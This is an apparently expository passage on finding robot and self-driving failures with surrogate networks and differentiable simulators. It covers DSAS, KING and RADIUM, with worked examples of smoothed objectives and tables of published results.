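Unlike the benchmarks, a robot test rarely provides exact gradients. A tester can instead train a network, called a *surrogate*, to predict the test's result, and then differentiate the network. Testers usually use surrogates to save simulator runs, since a prediction is almost instant and a simulation can take minutes, so the gradients are a by-product.

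Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used those gradients to search for failures of a robot arm that works with a person. Their method, DSAS, searches the surrogate with CMA-MAEGA, the variant of CMA-MEGA that keeps a threshold in each cell. They also built SAS, which searches the same kind of surrogate with the derivative-free CMA-MAE, so comparing the two methods shows what the gradients add.

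### What the surrogate predicts

DSAS first predicts where the robot and the person will move, whereas the simplest surrogate would map the scenario parameters straight to the objective and measures. In DSAS, one network turns the parameters into an *occupancy grid*, a 32 × 32 map of how the robot's movement is spread over the workspace. If the person also moves around, another network predicts a second grid. A final network predicts the objective and the measures from the parameters and the grids.

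The grids give the surrogate more to learn from. A simulator run with two measures gives it three numbers to predict, and each grid adds another 1,024. Nikolaidis writes that predicting the grids was essential for good performance in an earlier version of the method, which generated levels for simple games.

Write R(θ) and H(θ) for the predicted robot and human grids, and D for the final network. The predicted objective is f̂(θ) = D(θ, R(θ), H(θ)), and the chain rule gives its gradient:

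∇f̂ = ∂D/∂θ + (∂R/∂θ)ᵀ ∂D/∂R + (∂H/∂θ)ᵀ ∂D/∂H

The first term is the direct effect of, say, moving a box. The other two are the effects of the box on where the arm and the person go.

### The two loops

DSAS repeats the following steps until it has used up its simulator runs:

1. Start a new CMA-MAEGA search with an empty *surrogate archive*.
2. Run the search for many rounds, using the network's predictions and gradients in place of the simulator.
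3. Select some of the scenarios in the surrogate archive.
4. Repair any invalid ones. A mixed-integer program moves the objects as little as possible until they fit on the table without overlapping.
5. Run the repaired scenarios in the simulator, and file them by their true results in a second archive, the *ground-truth archive*.
6. Add the results to the training data and retrain the networks.

The first two steps form the inner loop, which doesn't run the simulator. The outer loop uses the simulator to check what the inner loop found. Only the ground-truth archive counts as output, so a bad prediction can waste a simulator run but can't add a false failure to the results.

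At first the networks predict poorly, so the surrogate archive is mostly wrong. But its scenarios still differ in their predicted results, and simulating them produces varied training data. Nikolaidis explains that the surrogate archive starts empty each round because the retrained network tends to fill different cells of the ground-truth archive, so the rounds together cover it more densely.

The predictions don't have to be exact. In Bhatt and colleagues' tests, only 2–4% of scenarios landed in the cell that the network had predicted, and the average miss was between 6 and 11 cells, summed over both measures. But scenarios that the network predicted would be spread across the archive were still spread out when the simulator ran them.

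### What the surrogate and the gradients each added

The first of three test domains was the joystick task described at the start, in which the arm guesses which of two objects the user wants. A scenario has nine parameters: four coordinates for the objects and five disturbances to the user's path. The objective is the time to reach the right object, capped at 10 seconds, and the measures are the distance between the objects and the amount of disturbance.

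In the other two domains, a person labels three boxes while the robot stamps them, and they can't work on the same box at once. The six parameters are the positions of the boxes, and the objective is the completion time, up to 100 seconds. In Collaboration I, the measures are the smallest distance between boxes and the highest probability the robot gives to a wrong guess about the person's goal. In Collaboration II, they are the length of the robot's path and the time spent waiting.

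Each method had 10,000 simulator runs. Bhatt and colleagues repeated the surrogate methods five times and the others ten times. The table shows QD-scores, which are sums of seconds over all cells, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Joystick task | Collaboration I | Collaboration II |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS (surrogate, gradients) | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| SAS (surrogate, no gradients) | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
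| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

Most of the gain came from the surrogate. SAS scored 17% to 29% higher than CMA-MAE, which is the same search run directly on the simulator. Adding gradients changed the score by +1.7%, −5.4% and +2.8%, and the last change was not statistically significant.

Both surrogate methods beat random search and CMA-MAE in every domain. They also beat MAP-Elites in the first two domains, but not significantly in Collaboration II. Bhatt and colleagues point out that small random shifts of the boxes easily produce different path lengths there, so MAP-Elites, the simpler method, had less trouble finding varied scenarios.

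On the joystick task, both surrogate methods also found failures in which the user steered almost perfectly and the objects were far apart. MAP-Elites found no such failures, so a designer relying on its archive could have assumed that the robot was safe under those conditions.

Whether a surrogate saves time depends on how long each simulation takes. A full search took 2 to 10 hours on the joystick task and 12 to 24 hours on the collaboration tasks. A collaboration scenario takes a couple of minutes to simulate, and on those tasks the surrogate methods reached high scores in less time and with fewer simulator runs. A joystick scenario takes only seconds, so training and searching the network took longer than the simulations it replaced.

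### Does the number of parameters explain the mixed result?

Bhatt and colleagues conjecture that gradients helped on the joystick task because it has nine parameters instead of six. They base this on the benchmark results, where CMA-MEGA gained most in very large search spaces. But those spaces had at least 1,000 parameters, and CMA-ES can easily learn a covariance matrix for nine parameters.

The paper's appendix reports two more tests of the idea. In one, the arm on the joystick task uses a different policy, following the user until one object seems likely enough to be the user's goal and then taking over. In the other, on Collaboration I, the search can also vary the person's speed and rationality, which raises the number of parameters from six to eight.

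| Setting | Parameters | DSAS score relative to SAS |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration I | 6 | −5.4% |
| Collaboration II | 6 | +2.8% |
| Collaboration I, variable person | 8 | −11.8% |
| Joystick task | 9 | +1.7% |
| Joystick task, second policy | 9 | +1.3% |

The gap on Collaboration I doubled with two extra parameters, but it should have narrowed if dimension were the cause. The lead under the second joystick policy is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

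The quality of the surrogate seems a better explanation. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that small changes in a person's speed or rationality alter the outcome a lot, which makes it harder to predict. In that setting, even SAS, the derivative-free surrogate method, lost its advantage, scoring 120,790 against 120,687 for plain CMA-MAE. On the joystick task, by contrast, both measures follow directly from the scenario parameters and don't depend on what the robot does.

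The prediction errors fit this account. On the joystick task, the average error was 6.5 cells for DSAS and 11.3 for SAS. On Collaboration I it was 11.3 and 9.9, and on Collaboration II 6.9 and 7.2. In each domain, the method with the smaller error also had the higher QD-score, though with three domains this could be a coincidence. Each surrogate was also tested on data from its own kind of search, so the better search might have led to the better predictions, not resulted from them.

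The joystick task also suggests an easy improvement. When a measure is a known formula of the scenario, such as the distance between two objects, a tester can differentiate the formula directly and use the network only for quantities without a known formula.

### Failures on a real arm

Bhatt and colleagues re-enacted four of the failures on a real robot arm to check that they were not quirks of the simulator. A volunteer copied the simulated person's movements while a depth camera tracked their hand.

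In one scenario that DSAS found, the person had finished the first box and the robot had finished the third. For each box the person might head for, the robot's rule picked the nearest other unfinished box. This was the second box if the person was heading for the first or the third, and the robot gave those two possibilities a higher combined probability than the second box. It therefore set off for the second box, where the person was actually going, and had to turn back. The first box still counted as a possible destination even though the person had already finished there.

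SAS found another failure that came from the arm's joint limits rather than a wrong guess. The straight path between two parts of the table brought the arm close to those limits, so it had to stop and plan a new route. In a third, the robot guessed wrong with a probability of 0.9 but lost little time. In the fourth, both partners worked smoothly until each needed the last box.

These re-enactments show that the failures can happen on real hardware if a person moves in a particular way, but not how often people move that way. The search also found bugs in the simulation. For example, small errors in the robot's description file kept the simulated arm from reaching some box positions that the real arm could reach.

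### Searching where the network is wrong

A search through a surrogate looks for scenarios with high predicted scores. Some of those scenarios are bad for the agent, and in others the surrogate overestimates the score. Distinguishing the two requires running the scenarios in the simulator.

The risk is greatest far from the training data. The collaboration task always ends by 100 seconds, but the network's output has no such cap. These networks consist largely of piecewise linear units, so they can extend a rising trend in a straight line well past the training scenarios. Moving a box off the table might then appear to keep adding delay.

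This happened when Bhatt and colleagues removed a penalty that kept the search near valid scenarios. On Collaboration I, numerical errors stopped all ten runs of SAS and all ten of DSAS before they finished. CMA-MAE on the real simulator completed its runs without the penalty but scored significantly worse. SAS failed without using gradients, so a search doesn't need them to exploit a network's errors.

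In the face-generation benchmark, CLIP's score stood in for a human judgement, and nothing checked it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that small changes in the settings sent CMA-MEGA and all the other methods too far from the inputs that normally produce faces, which filled the pictures with artefacts. With Beyoncé as the objective, only one of the archives that the Adam variant produced was free of significant artefacts. In the rest, bad pictures with high CLIP scores had replaced good ones found earlier.

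The Adam variant's winning QD-score on that task also came from CLIP, so the artefacts counted as successes. A tester who reported the surrogate archive without simulating its contents would also count artefacts as successes.

The problem persists in newer image generators. In *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models*, Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of two text-to-image models. On the first model, Adam followed the gradient of the CLIP score and reached the highest total score of any method, partly by adding irrelevant details that raised the score. A version of CMA-ES also added such details, without using gradients. CMA-MAE produced corrupted pictures on one model and, on the other, pictures of dogs when the prompt was for a glass of orange juice.

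An experiment on robot planning suggests that gradients can nevertheless widen the gap between a surrogate's predictions and the true results. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a *world model*, a network that predicts what state will follow from a state and an action. They searched it for actions that would bring a simulated robot to a goal, then compared the predicted distance from the goal with the true one. When they followed the gradient, the predicted distance shrank but the true distance did not, so the gap grew as the search went on. The cross-entropy method, which samples actions and refits a Gaussian to the best ones, produced almost no gap.

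Agrawal and colleagues searched for good plans rather than failures, but a failure search uses its surrogate in the same way. Their explanation is that gradient steps lead smoothly out of the region the training data covers, and that the surrogate's slopes may also be poor inside that region.

### Accurate values, unreliable slopes

Training a surrogate usually means reducing the error in its predictions. This doesn't directly penalize errors in its gradients, which can be large even when the prediction errors are small.

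Suppose a network predicts the braking car's overshoot perfectly except for a ripple of ±0.5 metres that repeats every 0.5 m/s of speed. Its average error is only 0.32 metres, but the ripple's slope reaches 0.5 × 2π/0.5 ≈ 6.3 metres per m/s. The true slope at the starting scenario is 3.5, so the network's slope varies between about −2.8 and 9.8. At roughly three in ten speeds near 20 m/s, the network's slope is negative, which wrongly implies that a slower car would overshoot further.

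The ripple would have little effect on a search that compares values at points farther apart. Raising the speed by 2 m/s adds 7.25 metres to the true overshoot, and the ripple can change that difference by at most one metre.

CMA-MAEGA is less vulnerable to errors in the surrogate's gradients than plain gradient ascent, because it ranks its branches by their predicted scores. If the objective gradient has the wrong sign but the predicted scores are right, branches with a negative objective coefficient rank higher, and the search shifts toward negative coefficients. This doesn't help if the errors affect every parameter differently, because then no multiple of the gradient is a useful direction.

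Bhatt and colleagues measured errors in the predicted values, not in the slopes, so their results don't show how much this mattered. A tester can check the slopes directly by running the simulator at a search point and again after a short step along each gradient, to see whether the objective and measures change as predicted. This takes k+2 runs for k measures, or four runs for two measures. The steps must be long enough for the change to stand out from any noise in the simulator.

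### Remedies

DSAS's main protection against the network's errors is its outer loop. If the search exploits an error, the next batch of simulator runs includes the scenarios that exploit it, and the network learns their true scores. This works best when the errors lie in regions the search will visit again.

Retraining the surrogate doesn't necessarily improve its gradients. In a similar loop, Agrawal and colleagues planned with gradients, ran the resulting actions in the simulator and trained the world model on the outcomes. The extra data did not improve gradient-based planning and barely changed the smoothness of the landscape. DSAS retrains on a more varied set of scenarios, which may help, but no experiment has tested whether this improves the gradients.

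*Adversarial training* did work. This method alters the state and action in each training example slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway. The landscape became smoother, and gradient-based planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. But if a slightly shorter gap turns a near miss into a crash, training the model to ignore small changes could blur the boundary that a failure search is meant to find.

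Averaging is a gentler way to smooth the slopes. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest borrowing a technique from generative art that scores many randomly altered copies of a picture and averages the scores. A detail that fools CLIP in one exact picture then has less effect on the result. For the braking car, the equivalent is to average the prediction over nearby speeds. A window 0.5 m/s wide cancels the ripple and leaves the true slope of 3.5.

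A penalty can keep the search out of invalid regions. DSAS subtracts a penalty based on how far the mixed-integer program had to move objects to repair the scenario. The penalty has to grow faster than the false gain. In the braking example, each metre that the obstacle moves behind the car adds a metre to the overshoot, so a penalty of one point per metre would only cancel the gain, while two points per metre would lower the score. The published algorithm applies the penalty after calculating the gradients, so the penalty changes how the branches rank but not the directions available to them.

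The surrogate can also be wrong about valid scenarios that are unlike its training data, and repair costs don't prevent this. The search can instead limit its distance from that data. This is simple with an image generator, whose inputs come from a known distribution. A random Gaussian input with 512 entries nearly always has a length close to √512, or 22.6, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis propose keeping the search within a sphere of that radius, though their own runs relied on small learning rates instead. Ordinary scenario parameters have no such radius, but a tester could penalise the distance to the nearest scenario already simulated. A tight limit would rule out unusual failures, so it should loosen as the outer loop adds data.

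Janmohamed and colleagues instead set a minimum score for entry to the archive, because their search kept invalid pictures for being unusual. For example, when the prompt was for a roast turkey, a picture of a live one could stay in the archive. The threshold removes only pictures that CLIP scores low, so it misses those that score high for the wrong reasons. In failure search, only the simulator can filter out such false positives.

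### World models as surrogates

Recent surrogates for agent testing predict more of the test than DSAS does. *DreamTest* trains a world model on the log of an agent's training, which includes the agent's actions. Given a new scenario, the model generates several imagined episodes. At each step, it predicts the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that the ending is a failure. The scenario's score is the product of these two probabilities, summed over the steps of each episode and averaged over the episodes.

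This turns a pass-or-fail test into a score between 0 and 1 that changes gradually, which is what a gradient needs. The imagined episodes could also supply measures, such as the closest approach to an obstacle. DreamTest searches with ranking, a genetic algorithm and hill climbing, and uses neither the score's gradient nor such measures. With the same number of simulator runs, its best combinations found 22% to 79% more new failures than the strongest rival on three tasks. *The Pursuit of Diversity* also trains a surrogate to predict failure and searches it without measure gradients. DSAS therefore remains the clearest test of DQD through a surrogate in failure search.

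Applying DQD to a world model requires the model to predict failures well, and many models don't. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, gave robot world models 484 action sequences that fail when a robot carries them out. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model predicted success for 80% of them. Such a surrogate's failure score is nearly flat across many real failures. If the search normalises the gradient, it takes full-length steps in a direction that may be mostly noise.

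Training on failures confirmed by execution cut the figure to between 30% and 43%. The choice of failures mattered as much as including them at all. With the same number of failures and the same amount of training, constructed counterfactual failures separated the predicted values of success and failure by 0.124, compared with 0.014 for failures collected by running the robot's policy. Xu and colleagues also warn against judging a model by its optimism alone, because a model that always predicted failure would show no optimism.

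A surrogate trained only on an agent's training log can also guide the search towards weaknesses that the agent no longer has. The DreamTest team re-ran 4,547 parking scenarios from such a log with the finished agent. The agent passed 71 that it had failed during training and failed 20 that it had passed, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

Predicting whether a run fails is also easier than predicting where failure begins. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on how robots fail, at what stage, and which small changes to a scene turn success into failure. It found substantial gaps in what the models capture about failures. Errors about those small changes are the most damaging to a gradient search, because they make the gradients wrong near the boundary between success and failure.

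## Gradients through a differentiable simulator

A tester can differentiate the test itself, from the scenario parameters through every simulated step to the score, instead of using a surrogate that imitates it. Nikolaidis says this is usually impossible because the agent keeps interacting with its environment and the objective and measures often have no derivatives. A few research groups have still found failures this way by writing simpler simulators or leaving the hardest part of the computation out of the gradient. Their methods search for severe or likely failures, but they are not quality-diversity searches because they have no measures or archive.

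### The chain from scenario to outcome

At each time step t of a simulated test, a renderer R turns the world state sₜ into an observation o, such as a camera image. The tested agent π turns the observation into an action a, such as braking. The dynamics F then compute the next state from the current state, the action and the scenario parameters θ. The objective and measures are functions of the resulting sequence of states.

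Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, apply the chain rule to this loop. If Dₜ holds the slopes of the state at time t with respect to the scenario parameters, then

Dₜ₊₁ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂s) Dₜ + (∂F/∂a)(∂π/∂o)(∂R/∂s) Dₜ

The term ∂F/∂θ is the scenario's direct effect at the current step, for example through the steering it sets for another car. The middle term carries forward differences from earlier steps. The last term is the agent's reaction, because a different state gives a different image, which leads to a different action. A parameter that affects only the image, such as lighting, adds a further term that also passes through the agent.

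A complete gradient requires a useful slope at every link in this chain, starting with the step that turns parameters into a scene. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searches for dangerous manoeuvres by other cars and replaces each candidate with the nearest trajectory from a set of plausible ones. A small change in the candidate usually selects the same trajectory, so the slope is zero. This was not a problem for *AdvSim* because its search is derivative-free. Some discrete choices can be made continuous. In a power-grid test, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) gives each transmission line a continuous parameter and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so that a line can fail gradually.

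Rendering is often the hardest step to differentiate, because a pixel changes abruptly when the edge of one object passes in front of another. Rendering alone made some tasks in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* non-differentiable. A simple top-down map of the road is easier to differentiate than a camera image.

A tester can differentiate through a neural-network agent if they have access to the network itself, not just its outputs. A rule-based agent may not have useful derivatives. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested a driver that brakes at 7 m/s² whenever another vehicle is within 5 metres and roughly ahead. Moving that vehicle from 5.1 metres to 4.9 makes the driver brake at 7 m/s², but moving it from 4 to 3.9 changes nothing. The derivative of braking with respect to distance is zero on both sides of the threshold,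 so the gradient doesn't reflect the driver's main reaction.

The dynamics of a car are relatively simple. Driving tests often use the *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel. The car's x and y coordinates change at rates v cos ψ and v sin ψ, where v is the speed and ψ the heading. The heading changes at a rate of v tan(δ)/L, where δ is the steering angle and L the distance between the wheels. These formulas are smooth in ordinary driving. The dynamics of robots that push or grasp objects are harder to differentiate because contact begins and ends suddenly.

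### Softening the objective

Most failure scores contain a step that has no useful slope, and testers replace it with a smooth approximation. The most common case is the closest distance between two vehicles during a run. The minimum of the distances d₁ to d_N does have a slope, but only at the single closest moment, and this moment can jump when the scenario changes slightly. Dawson and Fan use a smooth minimum instead:

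softmin(d) = −(1/b) log Σₜ exp(−b dₜ)

Suppose the distances at five moments are 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.5 metres. With b = 10, the smooth minimum is 0.96 metres, and the three closest moments supply 9%, 67% and 24% of the gradient. With b = 100, the value Dawson and Fan chose, the smooth minimum is almost exactly 1.0 metres and nearly all the gradient comes from the closest moment. A smaller b spreads the gradient over more moments but makes the distance less accurate. For N time steps, the error is at most log(N)/b, which is about 7 centimetres when N = 1,000 and b = 100.

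Dawson and Fan similarly soften the yes-or-no question of whether a swarm of drones stays connected. They define the strength of the link between two drones a distance d apart as the sigmoid of 20(R² − d²), which fades smoothly around the communication range R. With a range of 1 metre, a pair 0.9 metres apart has a link strength of 0.98 and a pair 1.1 metres apart has 0.01. From all the links, they compute the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, which falls to zero when the swarm splits into separate groups. The objective rises steeply as this eigenvalue approaches zero.

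Traffic rules and task requirements often combine several conditions over time. *Temporal logic* expresses such rules formally, and a *robustness score* says by how much a run satisfies or breaks them. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, "at some point" becomes a maximum, and "and" becomes the smaller of two scores. Suppose a car must always stay 2 metres from other vehicles and at some point come within 0.5 metres of its goal:

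robustness = min( minₜ(dₜ − 2), maxₜ(0.5 − rₜ) )

Here dₜ is the distance to the nearest vehicle and rₜ is the distance to the goal. If the car comes within 1.4 metres of another vehicle and 0.2 metres of its goal, the two parts are −0.6 and 0.3, so the robustness is −0.6. A failure search would maximise the negative of the robustness, using smooth versions of the minimum and maximum. When a rule mixes metres with metres per second, the tester first has to put them on a common scale, because otherwise the choice of units determines which condition counts as the worst.

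### Measures that soften well, and measures that don't

CaDRE is a useful test case because its quality-diversity search for car crashes has explicit formulas for the measures. It perturbs one car's steering and acceleration at each time step and simulates the result with a bicycle model. The search is derivative-free, so Huang and colleagues did not need smooth formulas.

Their first measure is the average size of the steering perturbation. It depends almost entirely on the scenario parameters, so a tester could differentiate it without going through the agent. The absolute value has a kink at zero, which √(δ² + ε²) smooths out. But the slope of this formula is zero at δ = 0, so a search that starts from an unperturbed scene gets a zero gradient for this measure. The search should start from a small random perturbation instead.

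The time of impact is harder to differentiate because the simulator records it as a whole number of time steps, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere. One remedy is to average the times, weighting each by its share of the smooth minimum's gradient. In the example with five distances, the closest moment is step 3 and the weighted average is 3.15. This works when there is only one close approach, but if two cars come equally close at steps 10 and 60, the average is step 35, when nothing happens. Another remedy is to calculate how the exact moment of contact shifts. If two cars close at 10 m/s, an extra metre between them delays the crash by 0.1 seconds. At 0.1 m/s, the same metre delays it by 10 seconds, so the slope becomes unreliable for cars that barely touch.

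The impact angle is smooth except directly behind the tested car, where it jumps from 180° to −180°. Two nearly identical rear impacts can therefore land at opposite ends of the archive. Using the sine and cosine of the angle as two measures removes the jump but requires one more gradient.

Fault, for example, is a measure that does not soften well. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a crash as the tested car's fault if its front edge makes contact while it is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. They note that a slight change in the starting scene can shift the fault from one car to the other. A sigmoid could smooth the speed condition, but a value halfway between "front edge" and "side" would not describe any real crash. Wu, Wei and colleagues trained their scenario generator by reinforcement learning, which does not need the measure's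 derivatives.

CMA-MEGA can take its gradients from the smooth formulas, then run each branch in the ordinary simulator and archive it by its exact time, angle and outcome, so a poor approximation wastes branches but does not make the archived values wrong.

### KING: leaving the agent out of the gradient

In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) asked whether the whole chain has to be differentiable to find car crashes. They tested a neural-network driver in scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The driver received an overhead map of its surroundings, and the search controlled the throttle and steering of one, two or four other cars. Each run lasted 20 seconds, with four decisions per second, so a scenario had 160, 320 or 640 parameters.

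The objective rewarded a small average distance between the tested car and the nearest of the others. Penalties discouraged the other cars from leaving the road or hitting one another. The search optimized these smooth scores, but success required the outlines of the tested car and another car to overlap, without any of the other cars leaving the road or hitting one another.

Another car's steering affects the distance through a *direct path*, by moving that car, and an *indirect path*, because the tested driver sees the movement and responds. KING simulates the response in full but treats the driver's actions as fixed when it computes the gradient. This drops the last term of the formula for Dₜ₊₁, so the gradient passes only through the bicycle model, and the renderer and the driver don't have to be differentiable.

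This shortcut can overstate the effect of early steps, as the braking car shows. Suppose the car follows another for five steps, and the tester chooses how far the car in front moves in each step. Whenever the gap shrinks by a metre, the driving system moves 0.4 metres less in the next step. Holding the front car back by one metre in the last step shrinks the final gap by one metre. Doing so one step earlier shrinks it by only 0.6 metres, because the driving system has time to respond. From the first step to the last, the true slopes are 0.13, 0.22, 0.36, 0.6 and 1, whereas the direct path gives 1 for every step.

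The two gradients are 34° apart, so the shortcut still points in a useful direction. If the driving system made up 0.9 metres instead of 0.4, the angle would be about 60°. This fits Hanselmann and colleagues' expectation that the indirect path matters more as drivers become better at avoiding attacks.

Each method had 180 seconds of computation per route, on 80 routes for each number of cars. The table shows the percentage of routes on which the search caused a valid collision.

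| Method | 1 car | 2 cars | 4 cars | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct path | 86.3 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 1.90 |
| KING, both paths | 78.8 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 68.3 | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 1.38 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5 | 30.0 | 21.3 | 29.6 | 4.43 |

KING reports a 20% relative gain over derivative-free search, from 68.3% to 82.5%, which is a difference of about 14 percentage points. Random search did almost as well as CMA-ES, so many of these crashes were easy to find. KING and CMA-ES also took similar times to find crashes on half of the routes, at 7.8 and 8.2 seconds, so the gradient seems to have helped mostly with the harder half. With four cars, the times differed more, at 6.4 and 9.4 seconds.

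Following both paths took 1.7 times as long per iteration and found fewer crashes in the time allowed. Because the comparison fixed the time and not the number of iterations, we can conclude only that the more complete gradient did not justify the extra time here. Bandit-TD, which estimates gradients from differences between simulated runs, did far worse than random search.

The shortcut also worked against TransFuser, a driver that uses camera and laser-scanner data from CARLA's own graphics engine, which has no derivatives. KING caused collisions in at least 80% of scenarios with four other cars. In hand-built intersection tests, the same driver had crashed on 17.5% of routes. Hanselmann and colleagues did not report how derivative-free search performs against TransFuser, so the result shows that KING is feasible with such sensors, but not that it is better than derivative-free search.

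In about a fifth of the scenarios, a rule-based expert driver could not avoid the crash, so these scenarios are weak evidence about the tested driver. The remaining crashes fell into six groups, including cut-ins, head-on collisions and side impacts at junctions. This variety came from starting on many different routes, and Hanselmann and colleagues sorted the crashes into groups only afterwards. Retraining the map-based driver on the avoidable crashes, mixed with ordinary data, cut its collision rate in the intersection tests from 17.5% to 8.1%.

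### Sampling failures with and without gradients

Dawson and Fan also wanted more than one failure per search, but they defined variety through probability. Their method draws scenarios from a distribution that favours those that are both likely and severe:

p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) exp(f(θ))

Here p₀ is how likely the scenario is in ordinary use and f is the failure score. The sampler repeatedly proposes a small change to a scenario and accepts or rejects it by comparing the probabilities before and after. The gradient-based version proposes

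θ′ = θ + τ∇log p(θ) + noise

where τ sets the step size. The version without gradients leaves out the middle term. The two samplers are otherwise almost the same, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the gradient. Neither has measures, so nothing stops many of the sampled failures from being of the same kind.

| Task | What the scenario varies | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Robots searching for hidden robots | The hiders' paths | 100 or 200 |
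| Drones flying in formation | Wind and radio links | 1,280 |
| Power grid | Failures of transmission lines | 20 or 80 |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | Starting height and attitude | 5 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | Size, mass, friction and sensor errors | 7 |

Dawson and Fan report that using gradients reduced cost by up to a factor of 10 and the number of iterations by up to a factor of 2. Their method alternates between sampling failures and improving the tested system, and the cost is that of the improved system on 100 random scenarios. Neither figure measures the failures found. Both steps used gradients, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from finding better failures. Computing the gradients also made the method take two to three times as long to run, which could cancel the saving in iterations.

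The advantage was greater on tasks with more scenario parameters, except possibly on the drone formation task, which has by far the most. The paper first describes the two samplers as performing similarly on that task, then lists it among those with a clear gain. The safer reading is that gradients made no clear difference there.

The paper also proves that the gradient-based sampler converges in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The proof assumes that the failure score has no sudden changes of slope, which excludes rigid contact. It also assumes that, at least far from the centre, log p₀ curves downwards more strongly than the failure score can curve upwards. If p₀ is Gaussian, its log has the same curvature everywhere, so the combined distribution can have only one peak. The guarantee then doesn't cover a search with several separate failure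 modes, the case that interests testers most.

Variety matters because ordinary gradient descent can miss many failures. On the formation and power-grid tasks, a method that alternated between finding failures by gradient descent and fixing them ended with every known failure repaired, but tests on 100,000 random scenarios then revealed many more.

### Gradients through a camera

RADIUM extends this approach to agents that use camera images, and its gradient includes the indirect path that KING leaves out. Dawson and colleagues could not use CARLA for this, so they wrote their own simple simulator and renderer. The renderer represents objects with smooth distance functions, and blurring the scene can smooth the gradients further. They tested highway driving, driving through an intersection, flying a drone among obstacles and grasping objects, with 4 to 30 scenario parameters.

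They also changed the distribution so that severity matters less and less once a run counts as a failure. Beyond that point, the sampler mainly favors more likely scenarios.

Gradients helped less consistently on the tasks with cameras than on those without. Ordinary gradient-based search for failures did no better than a derivative-free method, and Dawson and colleagues suspect that objects hiding one another made the gradients erratic. RADIUM's gradient-based sampler still beat its derivative-free version on some tasks. They credit the sampler's acceptance step, which can reject a large move caused by a bad gradient. The ranking step in CMA-MEGA gives similar protection.

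Rendering also made the derivatives slower to compute on most of these tasks. One intersection run took 2.2 seconds without derivatives and 6.7 seconds with them, and a drone run went from 0.4 to 1.8 seconds. The grasping run took about the same time with or without them.

At least some of the failures predicted in simulation also occurred on the track with a one-tenth-scale model car. The car failed in 5 of 20 random trials before retraining and in 1 of 20 after.

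Dawson and colleagues agree that KING's shortcut is enough for generating failures. They object that it can't be used to repair an agent that relies on images, because improving the agent requires the gradient that the shortcut discards. A tester who only wants to find failures can start with the direct path.

### Which simulators have derivatives

The choice of engines for robots is now fairly wide. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys differentiable physics simulators, and the engines listed below are among those for rigid and jointed bodies. They differ mainly in how they obtain derivatives at contact.

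| Engine | How it obtains derivatives |
|---|---|
| Brax | Records the steps it executed and differentiates them; built to run many simulations in parallel |
| Nimble | Solves for the derivatives of the contact equations, with optional heuristics for contact |
| Dojo | Differentiates a softened version of contact, which may differ from the simulated one |
| DiffMJX | Differentiates the executed steps, with optional substitute derivatives for contact |

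Shu and colleagues stress that two engines can simulate the same physics and return different gradients. Simulators often solve the equations of motion only approximately, so one engine may differentiate the approximate calculation it performed while another differentiates the exact equations. As with a surrogate, taking a short step along the gradient and rerunning the simulator at its usual settings will show whether the gradient matches the simulator.

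The survey also includes a 2025 method by Song and colleagues that works much like KING. It runs a full simulator without derivatives and computes the gradient from a simplified model that treats the robot as a single rigid body. Controllers trained this way have worked on real robots. The approach could suit testers who don't want to replace an existing simulator.

In driving simulators, the motion of cars is easy to differentiate, but the sensors and scores are not. Wu and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments in PufferDrive, a fast simulator whose cars follow a bicycle model. They still chose reinforcement learning, because the tested drivers were black boxes and the safety scores had no derivatives. A tester can write a bicycle model in an automatic differentiation framework such as JAX or PyTorch, but a realistic differentiable camera is much more work. In 2024, Dawson and colleagues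 knew of no ready-made environment that combined differentiable physics and rendering. In a November 2026 survey, Shu and colleagues still treat rendering as a separate field and note that combining it with differentiable physics raises questions that research in either field alone does not answer.

### Adding measure gradients

No published study appears to have run CMA-MEGA or one of its successors directly through a scenario simulator. DSAS, which searches a learned surrogate, comes closest. KING would be a natural starting point for running one directly, because it already has an objective gradient and hundreds of scenario parameters.

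Each measure would also need a smooth formula and its own reverse pass through the simulated run. With three measures, CMA-MEGA would draw four gradient coefficients per branch, compared with the 640 numbers that describe four cars' actions. Only the search point needs gradients, so the branches could run in the ordinary simulator. KING stops at the first crash, but this search would have to continue. CMA-MAEGA's thresholds would help then if all crashes received the same score.

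KING's shortcut removes the gradients of some measures. A scenario affects how hard the tested car brakes only through what its driver sees, so without the indirect path the gradient of this measure is exactly zero, and no mixture of coefficients can steer the search toward gentler or harder braking. Gradients with respect to parameters that change only the image, such as lighting or camera position, are also zero. Measures of the other cars' behaviour, such as their steering effort, keep their gradients. A tester who wants failures to differ in how the agent behaves would need the slower indirect path or a surrogate for the affected measure.

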